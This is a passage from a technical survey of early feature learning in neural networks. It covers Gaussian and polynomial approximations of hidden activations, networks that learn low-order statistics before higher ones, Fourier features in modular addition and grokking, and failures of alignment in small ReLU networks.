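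As with white inputs, the gradient is mostly a rank-one matrix along ĝ, the sample average of y x. If the largest input variance grows like d^p, the bound on the remainder is smaller than the bound on the main term by a factor of about d^{(1−p)/2}, so the gap between the bounds is wider when p is smaller.

If the label depends only on the cluster, g is zero and ĝ is pure sampling noise. The standard deviation of this noise along a direction with variance v is about √(v/n), so once v is comparable to d, a sizeable part of ĝ points in that direction. This can help when only one cluster has high variance in that direction, because neurons that respond to the direction can then distinguish that cluster from the rest.

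The main results show that replacing the network's hidden activations with simpler ones gives the same training error in the limit. The test error is also the same under one further assumption.

- A Gaussian model works if it is conditional. Given the cluster and the input's components along ĝ and the cluster's high-variance directions, Gaussian features with the same conditional mean and covariance can replace the hidden activations.
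- A polynomial model works if the step is not too large. Let the step size times the largest variance be of order d^γ. For γ below ½, a linear function plus independent noise can replace the activation. Degree 2 is enough up to γ = ⅔, degree 3 up to ¾, and so on, with no finite degree guaranteed at γ = 1.

A step of order √d in the paper's units corresponds to a step of order one in the last section. The linear case therefore matches the earlier finding that, for white inputs, steps this small cannot produce a predictor better than the best linear one. The new finding is that large input variance can substitute for a large step. In simulations with the same γ, the test error was lower when more of the product came from the variance.

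Demir and Doğan also tested the polynomial model on artificial images from a generator trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. They first centred and rescaled the images and added noise so that the data met their assumptions. The model had nearly the same test error as the network on two tasks, telling T-shirts from trousers and sandals from ankle boots. The experiment used γ = 1, which the polynomial theorem does not cover, so the approximation may hold more widely than the theorem proves. However, the preprocessing makes the experiment a weaker test of how well the approximation works on real images.

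### Why early predictions can be linear

The linear approximation can also last for many steps. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reported that networks start by learning an essentially linear classifier, but did not establish why. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved that this happens in a class of two-layer networks in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*.

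The network's weights start at order one, and its output is scaled by 1/√m, where m is the width. The inputs are linear combinations of d independent variables without heavy tails. Their average variance is 1, and no direction's variance grows with d. The width and the number of samples must both be at least about d^{1+δ} for some small δ > 0. The labels can take any bounded values.

For about d log d/η steps of size η, the network's predictions then stay close to those of a linear model trained with the same step size. The mean squared difference shrinks as a power of d. When only the hidden layer trains, the linear model uses x and a constant as its features. When the output layer also trains, it needs one more feature, which depends on the input's length. In an experiment where the label included the length, the linear model matched a ReLU network much less closely without this dependence.

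The proof uses the network's tangent kernel. In high dimension, two random inputs are nearly perpendicular, so x·x′/d is only about 1/√d. Expanding the kernel in this small quantity leaves mainly a constant and a term proportional to x·x′, which is the kernel of a linear model. If the inputs have variance above some fixed level in every direction, the approximation holds until the linear model has nearly converged.

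The result covers a nearly lazy period of training, which the network may later leave. It describes the network's predictions and does not show that any hidden neuron turns towards a feature. Networks with small initial weights and a smooth activation also begin with nearly linear predictions, but in their case this is because the activation is nearly linear close to zero.

Images do not satisfy the assumption about independent variables, so Hu and colleagues tested them separately. They trained a fully connected and a convolutional network, each with four hidden layers, to tell cats from horses in CIFAR-10 images reduced to 8 × 8 pixels. For about 1,000 steps, both networks had almost the same test loss as the linear model. After that, they began to fit parts of the labels that the linear model could not. On full-size images the early agreement was still very good, except that the convolutional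 network on CIFAR-10 departed from the linear model sooner. Hu and colleagues chose a small learning rate to make the early period visible, so 1,000 steps is not a typical duration.

### Means and covariances before higher-order statistics

A linear model trained with the square loss depends on the data only through means, variances and pairwise correlations. As long as a network behaves like such a model, nothing else about the inputs affects its training. These statistics make up the first two cumulants of the data, the mean and the covariance. Higher cumulants capture dependence among three or more variables and vanish for Gaussian data.

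In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) expanded gradient flow for a single neuron that separates two classes. The neuron's weights first point along the difference between the class means. The next correction comes from what the neuron has already fitted and turns the weights to Fisher's linear discriminant, which multiplies that difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance. The first correction from non-Gaussian structure contains the fourth cumulant.

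High variance can be a disadvantage in classification. Suppose two Gaussian classes have means that differ by (1, 1), and both have variance 4 along x_1 and 1 along x_2. The early direction is (1, 1), which classifies 67% of inputs correctly. The discriminant is (¼, 1), which puts less weight on the noisier coordinate and classifies 71% correctly.

To test deeper networks, Refinetti and colleagues built imitations of CIFAR-10. The simplest drew each class from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real images in that class. A ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, had the same accuracy on real test images for about the first 50 steps whether it trained on real images or on these Gaussian ones. With more realistic images from two generative models, the agreement lasted about 1,000 steps for one model and 2,000 for the other. Agreement also lasted longer with more realistic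 images in a two-layer network and in a ResNet18 already trained on another image dataset. The pretrained ResNet18 shows that the effect does not require small random initial weights.

The single-neuron calculation does not fully explain these results. Refinetti and colleagues point out that it does not extend easily even to two-layer networks, and that such expansions break down early when features are changing. The curves for real and generated images also stayed together longer than one would expect if the network used the third or fourth cumulants in full. The network may use only part of each cumulant at a time.

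*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on altered ones. CIFAR-10 images were edited so that one class had the mean and covariance of another. After about 1,000 steps, one type of network assigned more than 40% of the edited images to the class whose statistics they had been given, against 10% for random guessing. Later in training this share fell, often below 10%. This is more direct evidence than matching accuracy curves, because it shows that changing the low-order statistics changes how the network classifies images.

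They found a similar order in Pythia, a family of language models. In text, the counterparts of low-order moments are the frequencies of single tokens (words or word pieces) and of adjacent pairs. The models' loss on text that matched only the single-token frequencies of real text reached its minimum earlier in training than their loss on text that matched the pair frequencies.

The most controlled test with a two-layer network comes from Üre, Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data*. They passed Gaussian noise through a polynomial whose Hermite coefficients they varied to adjust the cumulants of the output. They trained a ReLU network with 512 neurons to distinguish these inputs from standard Gaussian ones, then compared its loss on this task with its loss when Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance replaced the non-Gaussian ones. The network used the mean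 and covariance first and the higher cumulants later.

However, changing c_2 to add skewness also changes the variance, because the variance of c_1 h_1 + c_2 h_2 is c_1² + c_2². The matched Gaussian version accounts for this within each experiment, but comparisons between settings of c_2 are harder to interpret. The paper's real-data test gave the same order, but it also used generated images, from a model fitted to Fashion-MNIST T-shirts, rather than the photographs themselves.

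### Correlated causes speed up the harder feature

*Sliding Down the Stairs* (Bardone and Goldt, 2024) offers an explanation for why networks learn higher-order statistics so quickly from real images, which is surprising if such statistics are hard to learn. In its task, one class is standard Gaussian. The other has a different mean, extra variance along a direction u, and a non-Gaussian component along a direction v. Bardone and Goldt rescale the inputs so that the covariance contains no information about v. A Gaussian variable λ sets the extra component along u, and a variable ν, equal to +1 or −1, sets the component along v. These latent variables generate the inputs but are hidden from the network.

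When λ and ν were independent, a two-layer network learned the mean, then u, and then v, with long plateaus in between. It took more than a million steps to start using v. When ν was the sign of λ, the network started using v after about ten thousand steps, and the plateaus disappeared.

The reason is visible in the leading equations for a single neuron. Let α_u and α_v be its overlaps with u and v, and let A, B and C be constants, with A and C positive:

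dα_u/dt ≈ 2A α_u + B α_v

dα_v/dt ≈ B α_u + 4C α_v³

B is positive when λ and ν are positively correlated and zero when they are independent. Both overlaps start at about 1/√d. When B = 0, only the cubic term drives α_v, and that term starts about d times smaller than α_u. When B > 0, the growth of α_u makes α_v grow too. This resembles a staircase target, except that the two directions are linked through the inputs instead of through a product in the target.

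For a single neuron and a small learning rate, Bardone and Goldt prove that learning v takes at least about d³ samples when the latent variables are independent but only about d² log² d when they are correlated. A larger learning rate reduces the number for correlated variables to about d log² d, but their proof for independent variables does not extend to d³ samples at that rate. The result for correlated variables also requires α_u and α_v to start with the same sign, which happens in half of all runs. In a wide network, some neurons will meet this condition.

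The correlation also makes v visible in the covariance, but this seems to explain only part of the speed-up. With the values in their experiment, the direction of highest variance has an overlap of about 0.29 with v. As the network trained, they also tested it on Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance. Its loss on these inputs matched its loss on the original task for only about ten thousand steps, after which it was using non-Gaussian information too. The covariance seems to give neurons a head start towards v, and the higher cumulants then take over.

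A smooth loss curve on CIFAR-10 is consistent with this explanation, but does not prove that images have latent variables of this kind. The correlation must also be between the latent variables, because reducing only the angle between u and v did not speed up learning.

### When the target has as many directions as the input

A network can also learn low-order statistics first when the inputs are white, if the target depends on many directions. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) studies a two-layer network that learns from labels generated by another of the same size. The width m grows in proportion to d, a regime called extensive width. All output weights are fixed and equal, and each step uses a fresh sample.

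With m neurons in each network, there are m² overlaps between learned and target neurons, too many to follow one by one. Zhou and colleagues instead track

Q_p = (1/m) Σ_{i,j} (overlap of neurons i and j)^p.

Q_1 measures how well the network has learned the target's linear part, and Q_2 does the same for the quadratic part. In simulations, the overlaps are nearly Gaussian early in training. Assuming they are jointly Gaussian gives closed equations for Q_1 and Q_2.

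| Stage | Steps for step size η, ignoring logarithms |
|---|---|
| Q_1 changes: linear part | d/η |
| Q_2 changes: quadratic part | d²/η |
| Single neurons specialise | d^{1+r/2}/η |

Here r is the lowest degree above 2 in the activation's Hermite expansion. For ReLU, r is 4, so each stage takes about d times as long as the one before. For tanh, r is 3, and the quadratic stage is missing because tanh has no degree-2 component. Measured specialisation times matched the formula in networks with up to 560 neurons and 560 inputs.

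During the first two stages, the overlap between each neuron and each target neuron stays near 1/√d, as small as for random vectors. The neurons collectively fit the linear and quadratic parts of the target, but none of them resembles a target neuron. A search for single interpretable neurons at this point would find nothing, even though the hidden layer has already learned a lot.

Learning the first two parts also helps the third stage, because once the network has fitted them, further training keeps correcting random deviations in them, which reduces the noise that builds up in the individual overlaps. Some ReLU neurons can still settle opposite to their target neuron, because the even-degree terms that drive them are the same for a direction and its opposite. The network cannot compensate for this when its output weights are fixed. Zhou and colleagues leave the effect of structured inputs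 on these stages to future work.

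## Which representations form in arithmetic tasks and deeper networks

The neurons in a hidden layer can fit a target together even if none of them resembles any part of it. In other networks, single neurons end up with a recognisable role. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who examine the parts of trained networks to find out how they compute, have found some of the clearest examples of such neurons in networks that do arithmetic.

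### Modular addition and Fourier features

In modular addition, the network adds two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and outputs the remainder when the sum is divided by p. With p = 20, for example, 15 + 9 gives 4. The numbers form a circle like the hours on a clock, and adding b means moving b places around it.

Trained networks use this circle. A neuron's weights, plotted against the p numbers, follow a wave cos(2πka/p + phase), where the frequency k is the number of full waves around the circle. Such a wave is called a Fourier feature. The product of a wave in a and a wave in b contains a wave in a + b, because cos A cos B = ½ cos(A + B) + ½ cos(A − B).

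Kunin and colleagues explain these features with the utility, a small neuron's correlation with the residual. They encode the number a as a fixed vector x of length p, shifted cyclically by a places, which we write as x_a. The entries of x sum to zero. The network receives x_a and x_b and must output x_{a+b}. Each neuron has two input vectors u and v and an output vector w, and computes

(u·x_a + v·x_b)² w.

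At the start of training, the residual is the target itself. The square contains the terms (u·x_a)², (v·x_b)² and 2(u·x_a)(v·x_b). For any fixed a, the target averages to zero over b, so (u·x_a)² does not correlate with it. The same holds for (v·x_b)². The utility is therefore

U = 2 E[ (u·x_a)(v·x_b)(w·x_{a+b}) ].

Each factor is a sum of waves. A wave in a, a wave in b and a wave in a + b have a product that averages to zero unless all three have the same frequency. This leaves

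U = (2/p³) Σ_k |x̂_k|³ |û_k| |v̂_k| |ŵ_k| cos δ_k,

where hats denote Fourier coefficients and δ_k measures how far the phases are from their best alignment.

If a share q_k of a neuron's squared length is on frequency k, with the best phases, that frequency contributes to the utility U in proportion to |x̂_k|³ q_k^{3/2}. When two frequencies are equally strong in x, an even split gives 2 × (½)^{3/2}, or about 71%, of the utility of using just one. The utility is highest when the neuron has a single frequency. If U were quadratic in the weights instead of cubic, the contributions would be proportional to q_k, and an even split would give the same utility as using one frequency.

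Kunin and colleagues prove that the utility is highest when u, v and w are all cosine waves at the strongest frequency in x. Their claim that there are no other local maxima looks too strong. If a small share q of a neuron's squared length shifts from a weaker frequency to a stronger frequency, the loss in utility is proportional to q, while the gain is proportional only to q^{3/2}. Every frequency in x therefore gives a local maximum, and some neurons can settle on weak frequencies from the start.

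### Strong frequencies come first

Neurons at weak frequencies still take longer to grow. This is the case κ = 3 from the discussion of plateaus, so a neuron with starting length ρ_0 and frequency k must wait at least

√(3/2) p^{3/2} / (|x̂_k|³ ρ_0).

Halving the amplitude makes this minimum wait eight times as long.

Kunin and colleagues tested the order with p = 20 and an encoding made of three waves. The waits below come from this formula, assuming neurons of equal starting length. The losses come from the paper's loss formula, which gives an initial loss of 6.56.

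| Frequency | Amplitude in x | Minimum wait, relative to the first | Loss once learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 64 | 0 |

The network learned the frequencies in this order, and its training closely matched Alternating Gradient Flows run from the same starting weights. Its 18 neurons formed groups, each with a shared frequency and different phases. A single neuron also outputs the unwanted terms (u·x_a)² and (v·x_b)², but six neurons at one frequency are enough to cancel them. Once a group has fitted its frequency, that frequency disappears from the utility of the remaining neurons, and the next strongest becomes the largest.

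The best directions for one neuron and the best fit for an aligned group are proven, but the full sequence is not, because the analysis assumes that a whole group activates at once and that training follows Alternating Gradient Flows.

### When all frequencies tie

Most experiments use one-hot inputs, with a 1 in position a and zeros elsewhere. Every frequency then has the same amplitude, so the encoding favors none of them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, showed that each neuron's starting weights determine which frequency it learns.

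Their neurons use the same input vector for both numbers, and they train with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. While the outputs are tiny, the network gives every answer a probability of about 1/p, and the leading equations have the same form as for the square loss. For a neuron with activation z², let α and β be the amplitudes of its frequency-k waves in the input and output weights. Let D be twice the input phase minus the output phase. Then

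dα/dt = 2p αβ cos D

dβ/dt = p α² cos D

dD/dt = −p (4β + α²/β) sin D.

(The paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its conservation law requires a plus.) These equations describe gradient ascent on pα²β cos D, the frequency's contribution to the utility. No other frequency appears in them, so the frequencies within a neuron "compete" only in that each grows independently and the fastest eventually dominates.

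As before with κ = 3, a small initial lead becomes a large one. If two perfectly aligned frequencies with α = √2 β start at β = 0.01 and 0.008, the second has only reached about 0.04 when the first reaches 1. A misaligned frequency grows slowly until its phases line up, and it shrinks at first if D is above 90 degrees. He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies in a neuron start with equal amplitudes, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate with high probability when p is large.

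They also trained 512 ReLU neurons with p = 23, using AdamW and standard starting weights. Each neuron ended with essentially one frequency, and the network covered all 11. The output phase was twice the input phase, as D = 0 requires.

The theorems assume a quadratic activation and very small weights, so they do not strictly cover this network. But one test suggests that the quadratic model keeps the part of the ReLU that matters, which is its even part. When He and colleagues replaced the trained network's ReLU with |z|, z² or z⁴, its accuracy stayed at 100%. With z or z³, which have no even part, it fell to about 4%, roughly chance. Training with z² from the beginning was often unstable, because a few well-aligned neurons outgrew the others.

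### From pairs to sequences

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of reversible operations in which doing one operation after another always gives an operation in the set. The rotations and reflections of a triangle also form a group, but their combined result depends on the order. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to output the combined result of k operations in a row.

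The counterpart of a frequency is an irreducible representation. It writes each operation as an n × n matrix so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the operations, and the matrices don't split into smaller blocks. For modular addition, the irreducible representations are the Fourier waves, all with n = 1. The triangle's group also has one with n = 2.

Marchetti and colleagues prove that a small neuron's utility is highest at the representation with the largest value of

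(strength in the encoding)^{k+1} / (C n)^{(k−1)/2},

where C is 1 for real representations and 2 for complex ones. For k = 2 and modular addition, this gives the cubic rule above. With one-hot inputs, all strengths are equal and small matrices come first. A real representation with n = 1 has 1.4 times the utility of one with n = 2 for pairs, but 4 times for sequences of five. This may be why earlier experiments, which used pairs, had trouble detecting the preference.

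The activation is a polynomial of degree k, and the proof again assumes that groups of neurons activate together and stay aligned. Longer sequences also need many more neurons to cancel unwanted terms. The construction for modular addition with activation z^k uses (k + 1)2^{k−1} neurons per frequency. For p = 23, that is 66 neurons in total for pairs and 1,056 for sequences of five.

Deeper networks can avoid this growth by combining two operations at a time. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, can do this with a width that does not depend on k. A feedforward network can combine neighbouring pairs in about log₂ k layers. Marchetti and colleagues built these solutions by hand and did not prove that training finds them. Their trained recurrent networks did learn representations one at a time, which is partial evidence that training can find such solutions.

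### How the labels reach the hidden layer

The results so far come from training on every possible pair of numbers. Training on only some of the pairs often leads to grokking, the delayed generalisation described earlier. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* uses a small-time expansion to study what the hidden layer learns in this case.

Let F hold the hidden activations, with one row per training example, let Y hold the one-hot labels, and let V hold the output weights. Centre F and Y so that their columns average to zero. The gradient that reaches the hidden activations is

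G = (Y − FV) Vᵀ.

If V starts near zero and the hidden layer has hardly changed, then V ≈ t FᵀY, up to a constant that rescales time. Substituting this into the signal gives t Y Yᵀ F, the leading term quoted earlier for small output weights. Before centring, the entry of Y Yᵀ for a pair of examples is 1 if they have the same answer and 0 otherwise. The signal therefore pushes a neuron to respond similarly to examples with the same answer, such as 3 + 4 and 5 + 2.

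Each neuron's column of this signal depends only on that neuron. With activation vector σ(Xw) over the training inputs X, the neuron climbs the energy

E(w) = ½ ‖Yᵀ σ(Xw)‖²,

which is large when its total activation differs strongly between answers. A linear activation gives zero energy on the full task, because each value of a and each value of b occurs exactly once among the examples for any answer. With z² and odd p, every local maximum is a single-frequency wave, and all of them have the same energy.

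If the hidden layer stays nearly fixed while V fits the training data, G shrinks, but not necessarily to zero. For a wide network with random features, G keeps the form Y Yᵀ F, and its size is proportional to the weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. In an experiment with p = 71 and 40% of the pairs, the network grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without it. Initializing V to zero removes the random part of the early gradient, and this made feature learning faster in experiments.

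He and colleagues saw the same effect of weight decay when they trained a network on 75% of the pairs for p = 23. By the time the network had memorised the training set, each neuron already had a dominant frequency, plus noise at other frequencies. Weight decay then removed the noise, and the test loss fell.

The energy also gives an estimate of how much data the features need. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* proves that on the order of p log p random pairs are enough to preserve the Fourier local maxima. For p = 127, p log p is about 615, out of 16,129 possible pairs. For a general group, a representation of dimension n needs about n² times as many pairs.

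In experiments, the share of pairs needed for generalisation fell as p grew, about as fast as (log p)/p. However, the theorem does not guarantee that training reaches these maxima. With 3,225 pairs for p = 127, training with the Adam optimiser produced Fourier features at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002, but at 0.005 it produced solutions that had much higher energy and did not generalise.

### Neurons that specialise in one cluster

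A neuron can also specialise when different regions of the input space follow different rules, as in the clustered data that Abedsoltan and colleagues used. A specialised neuron's weights lie close to the plane spanned by one cluster's centre and its predictive direction. Abedsoltan and colleagues measured the share of a neuron's mean squared activation that came from its own cluster to test whether such neurons were monosemantic, meaning that they respond mainly to one thing.

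With 50 clusters whose directions overlapped, 22% of active ReLU neurons were specialised, and nearly all of those got more than half of their activation from their own cluster. With GELU, 75% were specialised, but only 65% of those met that threshold. A neuron's weight direction is therefore not enough to tell which inputs activate it.

Their theorem explains how specialisation can begin in a ReLU network. Inputs in cluster c equal a centre μ_c plus standard Gaussian noise, and the label is h_3(v_c·x). All the centres and predictive directions v_c are perpendicular unit vectors. For a unit vector w, the correlation between the label and the neuron's activation works out as

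E[y σ(w·x)] = −(1/(K√6)) Σ_c (w·v_c)³ (w·μ_c) n(w·μ_c),

where K is the number of clusters and n is the standard Gaussian density. A neuron with no component along any centre has zero correlation, because the ReLU has no degree-3 Hermite component. A component along μ_c shifts the neuron's input away from zero and restores the correlation.

The best directions for a single cluster lie in the plane of v_c and μ_c, about 27 degrees from the line through v_c. An even split between two clusters lowers the correlation to about half.

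The proof treats each neuron independently, which the earlier error bound for small initialisation justifies. Each neuron's direction moves to increase or decrease the correlation, depending on the sign of its output weight. The mixed stationary points with non-zero signal are unstable, so almost every starting direction leads to a single cluster. Every cluster is equally likely by symmetry, and about 200 neurons are enough to cover 25 clusters with 99% probability.

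In the theorem, every neuron specialises early in training, but in the experiments fewer than a quarter of ReLU neurons were specialised after training. The theorem therefore explains how specialised neurons arise, but not how many remain. Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove that specialisation can greatly reduce the number of samples needed, though the proof is for the best-fitting network under a limit on the weights, not one trained by gradient descent.

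### What changes with depth

In a deeper network, each layer's gradient depends on the layers above it and its input depends on those below. Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculated one gradient step exactly for infinitely wide linear networks with mean-field scaling. They describe layer ℓ by how similar its activations are for two training inputs x and x′. At the start, this similarity is x·x′/d in every layer. After a step of size η it is

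x·x′/d + η² c_ℓ (ĝ·x)(ĝ·x′)/d², with c_ℓ = 1² + 2² + … + ℓ².

The vector ĝ is again the sample average of y x, so every layer first learns the same direction as a two-layer network. The new term is 30 times as strong in layer 4 as in layer 1.

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* sketches a different order for nonlinear networks, though only the linear result is a theorem. In its account, the lowest layer learns first because higher layers receive only random features until the layers below them have learned. The two results are compatible because a wide random linear layer preserves the similarities between inputs, so the layers above it can learn immediately.

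Even there, the new direction may not improve predictions. Bhandarkar and Hanin show that ridge regression on the changed similarities only multiplies the old predictions by a constant. When the inputs vary equally in all directions, this never predicts better than well-tuned ridge regression on the original inputs.

Narovlansky and Hanin (2026), in *Early learning in large residual networks*, studied nonlinear networks in which each layer adds a small change to its input. They let the width and depth go to infinity, then the number of samples, then the input dimension. They kept terms up to order t in the learning rate after t steps. The output is the same as in the lazy regime for the first two steps and first differs at the third.

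Training starts with a stretch of lazy behaviour because the output weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so terms with an odd number of them cancel. The same cancellation occurs in the two-layer expansion, where the product in the target x_1 + x_1 x_2 enters the output only at order t³. When Narovlansky and Hanin broke the symmetry by fixing all output weights at 1, the initial lazy stretch disappeared in their experiments.

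They also found that terms of higher degree in the input shrink by powers of d, so in the limit the output can learn only a linear function. They calculated this for three steps and conjecture that it holds for any fixed number of steps. In experiments, the output's nonlinearity fell roughly as 1/d, though they call this evidence only suggestive.

Narovlansky and Hanin conclude that such limits may be poor models of feature learning when the input dimension d is high. A less pessimistic reading is possible, because in the two-layer results some nonlinear features took a time that grows with d to learn, and training for a fixed number of steps would miss them.

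### Leading terms in transformers

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) applies leading terms of the gradient to the interpretation of transformers, the networks behind language models. A toy model without attention shows what such terms can contain. Let a matrix W give each token j a score for following token i, starting from zero, with N tokens in total. Under cross-entropy, the first change in W is

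dW_{ji}/dt = P(i, j) − P(i)/N

= P(i) [P(j) − 1/N] + [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)],

where P(i, j) is the frequency of the pair and P(i) that of the single token. The part with P(j) − 1/N raises the scores of common tokens, whatever came before. The remainder raises the scores of pairs that occur together more often than chance, so the first gradient already contains associations between tokens.

If W is a product of two small matrices, its strongest singular modes grow first, as in the linear networks described earlier. The part of W for common tokens has rank one. If this part is the stronger one, the model learns token frequencies before pair frequencies, the order Belrose and colleagues observed in the Pythia language models. The explanation is only an analogy for those models, because the toy model has no attention. The Pythia experiments also measured losses on altered text and did not test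 whether the weights followed these equations.

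## When early features help generalisation and when they hurt it

Early feature learning might explain why large networks can predict well from relatively few examples. On this account, the hidden neurons first turn towards a few directions, and the network then behaves like a much smaller one whose output depends on the input only through those directions. A function of a few variables takes fewer samples to learn than a function of all d coordinates, so the network would generalise.

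Early features help generalisation only under two conditions. The target must depend on the directions that the neurons pick, not just appear to because of noise or coincidences in the training set. Those directions must also be enough to fit the target, unless later training can add the missing ones. The best evidence that early features help comes from targets that meet both conditions.

### What a method with fixed features cannot do

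A two-layer network can learn almost any merged-staircase target from a number of samples proportional to d. Abbe and colleagues prove that any linear method needs on the order of d^k samples if the target contains a product of k coordinates. A linear method here predicts with a weighted sum of features ψ(x) chosen in advance. It chooses the weights by minimising the training loss plus a penalty on their squared length. Kernel methods, random features and lazy networks all fit this description.

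The proof has three steps:

1. The best weight vector is a combination of ψ(x_1), …, ψ(x_n), because any other component would raise the penalty without changing the fit. With n samples, the learned function therefore lies in a space of at most n dimensions. The labels determine which function in the space the method picks, but not the space itself.
2. The method does not know which k coordinates matter, so the same space has to serve every product of k coordinates out of d. There are about d^k/k! such products, and all of them are uncorrelated.
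3. A space of n dimensions cannot lie close to many perpendicular functions at once. If there are N products, the method captures on average at most a fraction n/N of a product's variance.

For d = 100 and k = 3, there are N = 161,700 possible triples. With 10,000 samples, a linear method captures at most about 6% of a product such as z_1 z_2 z_3, averaged over these triples. To capture half, it needs at least 80,850 samples. A staircase also contains lower-degree products, which are easier for linear methods, so Abbe and colleagues apply the argument only to the high-degree part. If the number of steps in the staircase grows slowly enough with d, the network still needs only polynomially many samples, while linear methods need more than any fixed power of d.

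The bound does not apply to the network because the network's features depend on the labels, so different targets lead to different hidden neurons. Most of the advantage comes from the intermediate steps of the staircase. Under the leap conjecture, ordinary one-pass training needs about d^(k−1) samples to learn z_1⋯z_k alone, which saves only one factor of d. The bound also does not apply to a linear method whose designer already knows which coordinates matter.

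### From aligned neurons to a sparse solution

Early alignment helps in the long run only if the network keeps the few directions it aligned with. In *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network*, Chistikov, Englert and Lazić (2023) followed training to its end in a case where the network keeps them. Their labels come from a single ReLU neuron, y = σ(v·x), and every training input lies within 45 degrees of v.

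They prove that gradient flow from small weights reaches zero loss at any width, provided at least one neuron with a positive output weight starts out active on some training point. Such neurons turn until they are active on every training point, while neurons with negative output weights turn away from the data until they are inactive on all of it. The neurons that remain active then grow and turn towards v together, staying closely aligned. As the initial scale goes to zero, the final network approaches one in which every non-zero neuron is a positive multiple of v. That network computes the right function everywhere, including for inputs far outside the 45-degree cone.

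In one experiment, a network with 200 neurons and 3,400 weights learned from 16 points in 16 dimensions. Small initial weights still led to good predictions on test inputs from a different distribution. The proof requires an initial scale that shrinks exponentially with the number of training points, but the experiment used scales between about 0.06 and 0.000015.

Having the fewest directions and having the smallest norm are different notions of simplicity, and alignment favours the first. Chistikov and colleagues found data sets that a network with two directions can fit with a smaller total squared weight than any network with one, yet gradient flow from tiny weights ends at a single direction. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) reports a similar conflict when training includes a penalty on the weights. Small initial weights led to a single direction and a poor local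 minimum of the penalised loss. Large initial weights led to three directions, a smaller norm and the global minimum, although a single neuron had generated the labels.

According to *Compressive Sensing* (2026), the extension of early-alignment results to ReLU networks with more than two layers seems to be wide open.

### Three points that no width can fit

Boursier and Flammarion constructed data for which one direction is not enough. Their theorem covers a range of data sets with three points in a V shape, such as the one below. A second input coordinate, fixed at 1, gives each neuron a bias.

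| Input | Label | Least-squares line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Two neurons can fit these points exactly, for example σ(0.1 − x) + σ(10x/9). But gradient flow from small weights, with each output weight at least as large as its hidden vector, ends at the least-squares line. It does so in three phases:

1. **Alignment.** All the labels are positive and all pairs of inputs have positive inner products, so there is only one extremal vector, the label-weighted mean of the inputs. Neurons with positive output weights turn towards it, except for those that start dead. Neurons with negative output weights shrink.
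2. **Growth.** The aligned neurons grow together and stay active on all three points. On these points they can only produce a straight line, and they approach the best one.
3. **Convergence.** The network settles on that line exponentially fast.

The residuals show why the network gets stuck. A neuron with a positive output weight that was active only at x = 0.9 would lower the loss, but no such neuron remains after the first phase. A neuron with a negative output weight could lower the prediction at x = 0, but any neuron active there is also active at one or both ends. Lowering the prediction at the ends would raise the loss by at least as much as lowering it at x = 0 would reduce it, so these neurons do not grow either. The mean squared error stays at 0.18.

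Adding neurons, even infinitely many, doesn't help because they align in the same way. Earlier proofs that infinitely wide networks reach a global minimum rely on neurons continuing to cover every direction. This coverage persists with differentiable activations or infinite data, but not in a ReLU network trained on three points.

Boursier and Flammarion also simulated three similar points just outside the theorem's range. By about step 3,000, the neurons with positive output weights had aligned or died, and the output was still close to zero. By about step 6,500, they had grown, and the fit was near the least-squares line. After two million steps, the network still computed that line.

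Small changes can prevent this failure. If the output weights start smaller than the hidden vectors, some output weights change sign during alignment, and the network then fits the three points. A leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs, also avoids the failure on these data unless the initial scale shrinks as the width grows. But on a larger data set that required eight neurons, a network ended up equivalent to one with five neurons, even though its output weights could change sign.

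In other settings, extra neurons do help. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) studied networks that learn from labels generated by a smaller ReLU network. Nearly all runs reached zero loss when the trained network had just one more neuron than the generating network. But extra neurons do not always remove bad local minima. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (2026) proves that, for three generating neurons at 0, 150 and 240 degrees in the plane, a bad local minimum exists at every width from three up if the output weights are positive. The proof does not show how often training ends at such a minimum.

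### When failing to fit the data is an advantage

Three points are too few to tell whether the low label in the middle is part of the target or noise. If it is noise, the straight line may be the better answer. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied a case in which the straight line is better.

The labels are y = β·x plus noise. The inputs are as likely to be x as −x, and their covariance Σ is close to the identity. At the start of training, the driving vector for a neuron with hidden vector w is E[y x 1(w·x > 0)]. The product yx has the same average over the noise at x and −x, and exactly one of these inputs activates the neuron, so the driving vector is ½Σβ for every w. Neurons with positive output weights turn towards Σβ, and the others turn towards −Σβ.

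In a finite sample, noise changes the driving vectors by an amount on the order of √(d log n/n). The extremal vectors stay close to these two directions when there are many samples, but with few samples there can be many more extremal vectors, up to about 2ⁿ for orthogonal inputs. The network then keeps enough different neurons to fit the noise.

The main theorem requires at least about d³ log d samples, small initial weights, and inputs whose component along β stays away from zero. A network of any width then converges to

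f(x) = σ(β_+·x) − σ(−β_−·x),

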